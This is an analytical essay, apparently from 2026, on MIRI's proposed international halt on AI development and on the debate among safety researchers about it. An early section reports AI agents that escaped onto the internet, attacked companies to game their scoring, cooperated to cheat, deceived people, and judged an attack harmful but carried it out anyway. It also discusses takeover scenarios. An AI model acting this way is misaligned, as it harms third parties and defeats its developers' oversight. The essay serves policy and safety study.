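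In November, Amodei followed his essay with proposals for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He was frustrated that Amodei asserted, without really arguing, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. The speed limit comes closest to what MIRI wants. Whether it would satisfy MIRI depends on what developers could do once they reached it, because slowing the approach to superintelligence helps only if someone uses the time to make it safe.

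### MIRI's reading of the summer

MIRI saw a political opportunity as well as a warning. It announced on its website that the global conversation on AI had begun, and Soares (2026) argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that people had to act on the warning signs immediately. On 16 September, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) published a longer account, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

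Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a steady escalation. By March, Anthropic had a model with hacking abilities they compare to those of a nation-state. OpenAI's agents began escaping onto the internet in May and attacking other companies in July. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI came only "kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July, and that the public didn't learn how bad things were until August. They borrow the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of successive secret AI "civilizations". They say the agents cooperated to cheat and gain resources, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group.

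Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the agents in much the same way, as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for its success. So he and MIRI largely agree about what happened and how alarming it was, but they disagree about whether to keep building stronger models more carefully or to stop.

### What the incidents can show about the theory

The incidents support MIRI's premise that developers don't choose the goals training produces. OpenAI was trying to make agents that were good at their tasks, but the agents it trained would attack a company unconnected with the task to learn how they were being scored. But many safety researchers less pessimistic than MIRI would have expected something similar. Amodei, for example, had written in January that some of what emerges from training might be coherent and destructive. The incidents are therefore stronger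 evidence against the view that alignment was nearly solved than for MIRI's views over those of its moderate critics.

The agents' behavior also roughly matched MIRI's claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources. They sought internet access and broke into computers in pursuit of a trivial goal, a high score. It isn't clear that they had any goal that would outlast the test. MIRI's full argument requires systems that persistently pursue long-term goals, and Redwood's diagnosis gives little support to that part. An agent that pursues only a high score may do great damage along the way, but it has much less reason to plan for a takeover years later.

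Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked whether the attack would be harmful, then attacked anyway when it had a task to finish. A developer that relied on its answers would have judged it safer than it was. This fits MIRI's warning that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. But the institute found the problem with a test, which is how the labs also hope to find such problems.

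The summer's events offer some support for Christiano's view that people can learn from failures. In 2022 he expected researchers to see misalignment in weaker systems before it became catastrophic, and they did. Hundreds of agents deceived people and worked together against their developer's wishes, but no one died, and investigators could study what had happened. However, learning from failures works only if people notice them and respond faster than the models improve, and OpenAI changed its training only in August, although its agents had been escaping since May.

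The incidents can't show whether a more careful AI system would also get caught. These agents left plenty of evidence, but a system hiding its goals until it could win would try to leave none. A recoverable failure also can't test MIRI's claim that the first critical failure will be final, or justify an estimate as high as 90% for the chance of extinction.

Christiano had become much more worried by November. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

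## The halt that MIRI proposes, and whether it could be enforced

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement showing how governments might enforce a halt. It includes limits on training, a register of AI chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

### From an article in TIME to a draft agreement

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Yudkowsky (2023) explained in TIME, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, why he hadn't signed it. He thought six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power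 anyone could use to train a system, then lower the cap as algorithms improved.

People reacted most strongly to his ideas about enforcement. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. The article came up at a White House press briefing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The reader thought it was time to take warnings about naive utilitarianism seriously.

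Soares published his list of government measures that October, and in December Bourgon took a more conventional version of the proposal to the US Senate. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he asked for a federal office that could license frontier AI development, and for a registry of the location, ownership and purpose of advanced chips. He also wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from countries outside the coalition, and he did not mention airstrikes. He thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's were "too nascent" to prevent a catastrophe, and that companies had an almost insurmountable financial incentive to keep going.

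In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four approaches. They prefer the one in which governments first build the "off switch" from MIRI's 2024 update and then use it to order a halt. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want governments to be able to order one. They also concede that a halt is difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy", since somebody still has to solve alignment while it lasts.

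### What the draft would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposed halt in fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

The first limits apply to training and are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese officials at the site. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted. Regulators could make exceptions for projects such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

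A separate limit of 10²³ covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the main limit. Many had public weights, so governments couldn't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues thought governments could prevent large modifications.

The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit computation instead. They set the limit slightly below the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Under these rules, the developer of the imaginary Juniper could keep selling access to it but could not train its successor.

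Governments would then have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and bring it into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

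Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster for training than for running a model. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow connections between chips, which would allow running models but not training them. They could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what a site was doing, the owner would have to switch its chips off.

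The ban on research is the most unusual part of the proposal. Governments would prohibit or monitor work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

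The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit other members. If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But as drafted, the council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each would therefore depend heavily on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

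A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order closer monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up hardware. If these measures failed, or there was no time for them, any member could take "protective actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Countries that never joined would face the same threat. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

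The halt would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have solved problems for years and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and when governments have strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades.

### How far a hidden cluster could get

The limit on unregistered clusters is consistent with the limits on training. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP8, a low-precision number format, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of that capacity. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without registration, would therefore do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The separate limit for existing models looks like the weakest of the three, because someone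 with half a million dollars and a publicly available model could reach it in 73 days.

A government that meant to cheat would use more chips. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 100 times that | How hard it would be to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 200 years | No registration required |
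| 100 H100s | 117 days | 32 years | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

So a country that hid a thousand chips could break the main limit in less than two weeks. But the limit is deliberately low, which gives inspectors room for error. The country would have to go well past it to build something more capable than the models people were already using. A run a hundred times larger would take several years or require a site that foreign intelligence services could probably find.

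Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If research continued at that pace, the hidden cluster of 16 chips could match its original two-year run in eight months after one year of progress, in under three months after two, and in less than four weeks after three. To keep the same protection, governments would have to reduce the largest unregistered cluster they allow from 16 chips to about five, then two, then less than one. They would end up policing home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

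Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Lowering the cap as algorithms improve, as Yudkowsky suggests, would help only for a time, so MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

The research ban is also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. A newer problem is that AI now does some of the research. The team warned that governments should halt AI development before AI could substantially automate it, because afterwards they would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025 the team didn't think models had clearly reached that point.

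METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models have since come much closer to it. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. Interviews with a few thousand scientists are a much weaker check if models can do a large part of their work. Governments that adopted the draft now would probably need to monitor what people asked existing models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring could become much harder, or even impossible, the longer governments waited. They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it in 2025, so at the very least it needs updating.

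### Why not one international project?

In the month the book came out, MIRI (2025) rejected the idea of governments merging AI companies into a single project and banning all others to prevent recklessness caused by racing. It wrote that even with tight international controls and no competitors, by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies.

A single project would have less reason to cut corners, but its researchers would not know how to align a superintelligence either. Scher and colleagues make the same point about regulators and international standards bodies. A defender of a single project could reply that, without rivals, it would be free to stop when it saw danger, whereas the labs say competition makes stopping very hard. That would be an improvement if the danger were visible in time, but MIRI doubts that it would be, for the same reasons it doubts that a lab could rely on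 its tests.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending a halt, but they want the alignment research to succeed before the project begins.

### China

Amodei thinks an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He would rather deny China advanced chips, so that democratic countries could use their lead to build AI more carefully. Barnett and Scher name him as one of two sources for a scenario they call the US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They rate this scenario's risks of loss of control, war and bad lock-in (such as permanent authoritarian rule) as high. For a halt, they rate the risks of loss of control and war as low and the risk of bad lock-in as medium. These ratings are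 MIRI's own judgements, and a reader more optimistic about alignment would rate the risks differently.

MIRI wants to restrict chips too. Bourgon asked for export controls in 2023, and the draft agreement would usually prevent countries outside it from buying AI chips. But Amodei wants the restrictions to protect a lead, while MIRI wants them to enforce a halt that would also apply to the United States.

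How much a lead is worth depends on how long alignment takes. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They guessed that if both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so a lead of that size would be well worth having. MIRI thinks the work could take decades, in which case only an agreement that includes China would be enough. Much of the dispute about China therefore follows from the earlier dispute about alignment.

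People can want a deal with China without sharing MIRI's forecasts. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher doubts that AI will set off an intelligence explosion but still supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement with China. Amodei has also moved somewhat closer to this position, since the last step in his September plan was to seek such agreements.

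Scher and colleagues at MIRI assume that the United States and China will suspect each other of hiding chips, so they want on-site inspectors and separate American and Chinese verification efforts. They admit that inspections could expose sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

It is much less clear what either country could do if the other broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The threat of force might deter a small country from building a secret data centre, but an American attack on China, or the reverse, would carry the risk of nuclear war that Yudkowsky wrote about in TIME.

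The agreement would therefore hold between the two only while both governments believed that superintelligence would kill their own people too. MIRI thinks this belief is why they would sign at all, but a later leader might decide that the danger had been exaggerated. Scher and colleagues mention some protections that don't depend on anyone starting a war, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or moving important equipment to third countries. They left these out of the draft, though the protections look more credible than a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

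Another objection is that such a system would help authoritarian governments by giving them new powers to monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that people could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company managed to build an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

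### Whether anyone has banned something like this

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that anything as valuable and as far along as AI has ever been banned. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article of their proposed agreement, and some are impressive. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Governments have also banned blinding laser weapons as a class.

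These examples only partly answer Alexander. Warships and warheads are expensive to maintain and earn nothing, and the countries that signed the treaties remained heavily armed. Nobody expected blinding lasers to transform the economy. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the precedents show such measures are feasible but don't show that they will work for AI.

The halt MIRI wants governments to impose would let people keep using current AI models and companies keep selling them. They would mostly give up future progress, which Hubinger thought people surrendered more readily than something they already had. But investors have already paid a great deal for that progress, so the companies would hardly treat it as hypothetical.

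The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest comparison, and it gives evidence both for and against the idea that a halt could be enforced. It has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived those four exceptions, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a halt would have to prevent every exception, because the world would not survive even one.

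### A pause without governments

A treaty this ambitious could take years to negotiate. In November 2026 the AI forecaster Nikola Jurkovic argued for pressing the labs to pause without governments.

There are good reasons to try. Only a few companies are at the frontier, and two of them had paused some training that summer without being ordered to. Their leaders were also unusually open to the idea. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly felt unable to slow down safely alone, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Anthropic had already said it would expect to join a verified pause.

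A private pause would be easier to start than MIRI's halt but much weaker. The companies would have no right to inspect a competitor that refused to join, and no way to keep chips from it. MIRI estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about half a year into an American pause. That could be enough time to repair a known fault, or for governments to begin talks while the most advanced models were on hold, but MIRI has decades of research in mind. The two proposals are therefore better as successive steps than as alternatives.

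### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they described smaller steps that might lead to one. The two heads of state would begin by issuing a joint declaration and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on vital infrastructure. Their governments would also start tracking chips and sharing information. Later they would notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

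MIRI thinks a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade a government to act. Soares wrote in September 2026 that estimates at least that high had become mainstream among AI researchers. Governments have been slower to treat this risk as a reason for limits on AI. In the United States, the companies' latest commitments were voluntary. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued in North Carolina on 2 September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth.

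The most promising change came from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September that the prime minister wanted to negotiate a global agreement and was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 29 November the heads of the UK AI Security Institute, who are technical advisers to the government, warned him in a letter quoted by Faisal that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Their warning is close to MIRI's own premise.

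Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
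- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law in Britain.

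None of the four guardrails limits training, requires a count of chips or restricts research. The first, read literally, might rule out superintelligence, since the institute itself says nobody knows how to guarantee that AI does what people want. In practice, a developer could claim to meet it with monitoring tools and an emergency stop, much as the labs do already. The compact is closer to the early steps in MIRI's plan, in which countries share information and learn to check one another's claims. Those steps would help MIRI even if Burnham never meant them to lead to a halt.

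Even this modest agreement will be difficult to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from the large technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The phrase "coalition of the willing" in the headline suggests that Britain might go ahead with whichever countries agree. That could work for common testing standards, but not for MIRI's halt, which needs both the United States and China from the start.

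## How other safety researchers and organisations answer MIRI

In an argument with Bensinger on X in April 2026, Scott Alexander doubted that anyone has ever banned something like AI. Both think AI could be catastrophic, and in theory Alexander supports MIRI's campaign for a pause. They disagreed about whether people close to the labs have been honest with the public about the danger, and whether MIRI does more harm than good by attacking them.

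### Bensinger's accusation

Someone had asked Bensinger what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and Open Philanthropy was one of its main funders. Bensinger complained that the movement had supplied much of the early money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He also thought it had spread some bad habits of thought, which he attributed to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Amodei and unnamed people around Open Philanthropy.

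He described three habits. The first is to take seriously only the risks that people can already see, and to dismiss as speculation any argument that a problem will appear only in more capable systems or that today's safeguards will stop working on them. The second is to demand proof selectively. The companies act as though they have alignment under control until sceptics prove it is intractable, but assume that governments can't coordinate until supporters of an international agreement prove they can. The third is to play down one's fears to avoid looking alarmist and to save influence for later.

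The charge about selective demands for proof is the most serious of the three, because it extends Soares's 2023 argument about the burden of proof from engineering to politics. Nobody has shown that a company can align superintelligence, or that governments can enforce a halt, so a consistent standard of proof would either rule out both plans or allow both. Bensinger complains that lab leaders apply a stricter standard to a halt, which would stop their work, than to the plan that lets them continue.

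MIRI is open to a similar complaint, since it gave up on finding a technical solution in time and then chose a political plan it considered very unlikely to work. But diplomats who fail to agree on a treaty can try again, whereas in MIRI's view nobody gets a second attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Bensinger also wrote that engineers normally have to show that a product is safe, and that no mature branch of engineering lets them go ahead just because critics can't prove it will kill people.

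He thought the third habit also damaged public understanding. People can usually understand an expert who says what he thinks, or a company that plainly wants money, but they have much more trouble understanding specialists who adjust what they say for complicated strategic reasons.

### Alexander's defence of the people inside

Alexander thought the accusation was untrue. Karnofsky had published a 50% estimate of the chance of doom, and had said he constantly told people "this is a terrifying situation". Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and had wished for another five to ten years before AGI. Amodei thought competition with hostile countries ruled out a slowdown for now, but he was very confident that he could arrange a slowdown with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if the United States stopped selling chips to China. Alexander holds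 roughly the same view, except that he would try to negotiate with China first. Neither Amodei nor Karnofsky had said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, and Alexander's explanation was that they don't believe it.

Alexander also asked what would have happened without Anthropic. If MIRI had had its way, he wrote, no safety-minded people would have joined a lab, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing with hardly anyone working on alignment. The world would have gained a couple of years in exchange, but he thought they would have been worthless. He cares about how far people have recognised the danger by the time it arrives, and he expected slower progress to delay that recognition by as long as it delayed the danger.

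This is a good argument about public alarm, which does seem to follow what models can do. It works less well for preparations that take years regardless of what models can do. Two more years would have helped anyone designing inspections or tracking chips, if that work had already started.

Alexander thinks all the available strategies will probably fail, so he wants the field to pursue many of them at once. He accused MIRI and a few people from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, of sabotaging the other strategies to force everyone into theirs. He said he felt like "a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting". He also worried that MIRI would spend any support it received on attacking other safety advocates while Sam Altman went on building AGI.

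Bensinger asked how his criticism was supposed to sabotage anything. In his January essay, Amodei had called belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and complained of people who thought about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. Bensinger saw no reason to count this as cooperation and his own replies as betrayal. He added that a lab leader's dismissal of the chance of an agreement with China is a much clearer example of a belief that might be self-fulfilling.

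### Shlegeris's objections to both

Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought both men were confused about who believed what. In his view, Bensinger had treated two groups that disagree as one. Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and others who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy had spent years trying to think through the dangers of misaligned superintelligence, so they were hardly ignoring future risks. Shlegeris thought the first habit reasonably described Amodei's and Kaplan's position, and that accusing Anthropic of the second was somewhat reasonable. He had never felt pressure from the Open Philanthropy group to play down his concerns. He advised readers to place very little trust in what Bensinger says other people believe.

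Another participant replied that Shlegeris was defending the wrong people, because almost nobody he had named still worked at the funder, which had since become Coefficient Giving. The participant thought Bensinger's description was partly a straw man but fitted Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, and probably also the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Shlegeris was almost as critical of Alexander. He thought people at MIRI criticize other safety work because they sincerely, though perhaps foolishly, think it is bad, not as part of a strategy to undermine anyone. He thought MIRI put almost all its effort into making people worried about misalignment and arguing for pauses, both of which he generally supports. He also doubted Alexander's suggestion that MIRI had made Amodei's job harder by giving worriers a bad name, because most of the people Amodei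 needs to persuade have never heard of MIRI.

He thinks MIRI holds mistaken beliefs about the risk, and that these lead it to make unpersuasive arguments and bad recommendations. He considers this the main reason to worry about MIRI gaining influence, and sees no problem with its openness about how high it thinks the risk is. This fits his earlier comment on the 2025 book, that weaker claims would have been enough for most decisions.

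### What Bensinger and Alexander withdrew

Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he meant to. His post had started as a follow-up to a remark that effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have had a good effect on AI risk, and readers who saw it alone missed that context. He called his phrase about Amodei and the "cluster" confusing and sloppy, because it blurred the present views of a few leaders with attitudes he thought were common in the movement. He admitted he had sarcastically written his criticisms into his summaries of other people's views. He also accepted that many past and present staff at Open Philanthropy had very reasonable opinions, and said he was unsure how much MIRI and the people around it were to blame for the movement's bad habits.

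Alexander retracted his claim that MIRI was trying to undermine effective altruists. He had seen some of MIRI's communications staff attack them and assumed the staff were speaking for the institute, until Yudkowsky told him otherwise. The mistake was easy to make because MIRI's staff often argue in public under their own names. Alexander apologized and narrowed his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and "maybe sort of Eliezer".

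Bensinger still believed that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly and had misled people about its scaling policy. Alexander still thought the world was better off with someone like Amodei running a leading lab. He described Amodei as somewhere between a friend, an ally of convenience and a negotiating partner. He thought Amodei might become a real ally if events proved the pessimists right, or a real enemy if the pessimists alienated him first.

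### MIRI's part in starting the race

Alexander had also written that any attack on Open Philanthropy should begin by admitting that MIRI was "directly responsible for all of our current problems". By his account, MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, interested Altman and Elon Musk in AI, and excited Silicon Valley about superintelligence. It had warned that the technology might destroy the world, but Alexander thought investors had paid more attention to the promise of enormous power. He argued that a more strategic MIRI might have foreseen this.

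Bensinger called the story a myth that people repeat because it is funny, and because Altman is good at spreading accounts that suit him. He doubted that MIRI had brought dangerous AI closer overall, and thought any such effect was small. He wrote that in his 13 years there, the fear of doing so by accident had been one of the most annoying constraints on everything he published. Shlegeris also found the charge unfair.

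Neither side offered much evidence. MIRI's caution shows what it intended, but a careful organisation can still give investors ideas. Alexander would also have to show that DeepMind and OpenAI could not have found their money and founders elsewhere. Bensinger accepts that kind of defence from other people, and said he is usually sceptical of blaming someone for speeding up the AI race, because someone else might have done the same thing. He made an exception for effective altruists, because he thought their unusual combination of traits and views would have been hard to replace.

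Bensinger drew a different lesson from the early history. When MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI, people told its staff that it was crucial to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis could not be trusted. Later, many of the same people supported Anthropic as an improvement on OpenAI. Bensinger thought that people around Open Philanthropy had repeatedly failed to distinguish a lab slightly better than its rivals from one good enough to succeed. This distinction also limits Alexander's argument, which shows at most that the world is better off with Anthropic than with its competitors alone.

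### Whether Amodei hides his fears or doesn't have them

In his reply to Alexander, Bensinger accepted that anyone could find alarming remarks by Amodei. He proposed judging honesty by what an ordinary person would learn from Anthropic's average statement, giving more weight to the statements it publicizes most. Amodei had given the 25% figure on stage because someone asked him, while Anthropic's front page had no banner warning the public in plain words and asking them to write to their representatives. Bensinger also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although Amodei expected very powerful AI within a few years.

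Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood, made a related criticism of Amodei's January essay. He thought it strongly implied that Anthropic could handle the danger if a small lead gave it time to be careful, and he expected many of the company's safety staff to disagree.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), which Soares posted in November under his screen name, gives a more recent example. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei began talking about an employee who had just resigned, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high.

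Shlegeris has a simpler explanation for some of this, that Amodei isn't very worried about AI taking over. He thinks Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 5%, a position Shlegeris considers indefensible. Alexander basically agreed, but added that Amodei sees a much higher risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. If Shlegeris is right about the 5%, misalignment makes up less than a fifth of the 25% chance that Alexander quoted, so Amodei's 25% figure is poor evidence that he shares MIRI's main fear. It would also mean that Amodei was being more honest than Bensinger thinks when he declined to sound like MIRI.

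This does not answer the whole complaint. A 5% chance of AI seizing control would still be a remarkable thing for a company to say about its own product, and a listener might not guess it from phrases like "long-term risks". More candour would help address the accusation that Amodei hides his beliefs, but it might make matters worse for critics who think the beliefs themselves are wrong, because the public would hear a confident expert put the danger far lower than MIRI or Shlegeris does.

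### Joining a lab

People who accept that the danger is serious still have to decide whether to work for the companies creating it. Joe Carlsmith, one of the Open Philanthropy researchers Shlegeris had in mind, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution. In a long public post, he explained the decision and raised most of the objections to it himself.

One objection specific to the job was that most of the risk of a takeover may come from models that disobey their instructions, and writing better instructions would do little about that. Carlsmith gave this some weight. But he thought a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, and he expected the content of the instructions to affect how reliably models follow them. *Teaching Claude Why* gives him some support, since training on documents about the constitution reduced blackmail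 in a very different setting.

The more general objection is that frontier labs do more harm than good, so nobody should work for one. Carlsmith thought Anthropic's overall effect was probably positive, because he felt worse about the world when he imagined it without the company. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, but he also didn't think the decision to work there depended on it. He knew people doing valuable safety work at companies he considered more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and Hubinger's work at Anthropic seemed worthwhile to him either way.

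Carlsmith agreed that slowing or stopping development was extremely important, but he didn't want the field to rely on it entirely, because somebody still has to learn how to make the systems safe. MIRI's supporters might say that anyone who wants to restrain the labs should do it from outside, since a company will resist being restrained. Carlsmith thought insiders could help with restraint too, by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. MIRI doesn't deny that safety research is necessary, but it doubts that the research can succeed before the companies doing it have built something lethal.

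Carlsmith said less in answer to some other worries. He accepted that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent, and that he was adding to the problem. He negotiated the right to publish without the company's approval on anything except his work there, but he knew that informal pressure, shares and a good salary might still affect what he said. He also wondered whether working there would change what he believed. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company, though he refused to decide in advance that any change of mind would be a mistake.

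### Leaving one

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave people in Carlsmith's position the opposite advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A few had already left by then. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of what leaving felt like. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter in November.

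He believes that Anthropic, where he works, chooses altruistic people, that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and that the company deserves a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices. These include admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

Zarkesh argues that good intentions made Anthropic harder to correct. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and each compromise that does so becomes easier to justify. He says the company at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities research, later decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. It also had a reason to keep distrusting its competitors, because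 its own case for racing would weaken if they looked better.

Zarkesh writes that he did not fully recognize his motivated reasoning until he had left. Carlsmith had worried about roughly this, and it makes the favourable judgements of people who still work at the labs somewhat less convincing. But leaving can distort judgement too, because someone who has given up a job and talked to hundreds of people outside the company will naturally look for reasons why leaving was right.

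Zarkesh also now thinks the other labs share more of Anthropic's concerns than its staff assume. If he is right, that weakens Alexander's picture of a world without Anthropic, which relies on those labs being worse. He was impressed that OpenAI had published its models' text-prediction losses, which labs normally guard closely, as a step towards common limits, though he allows that OpenAI may have favoured this measure because it suited the company. He wants Anthropic to keep operating but to trust its competitors enough to slow down with them, which is closer to Amodei's September proposals than to MIRI's proposed halt.

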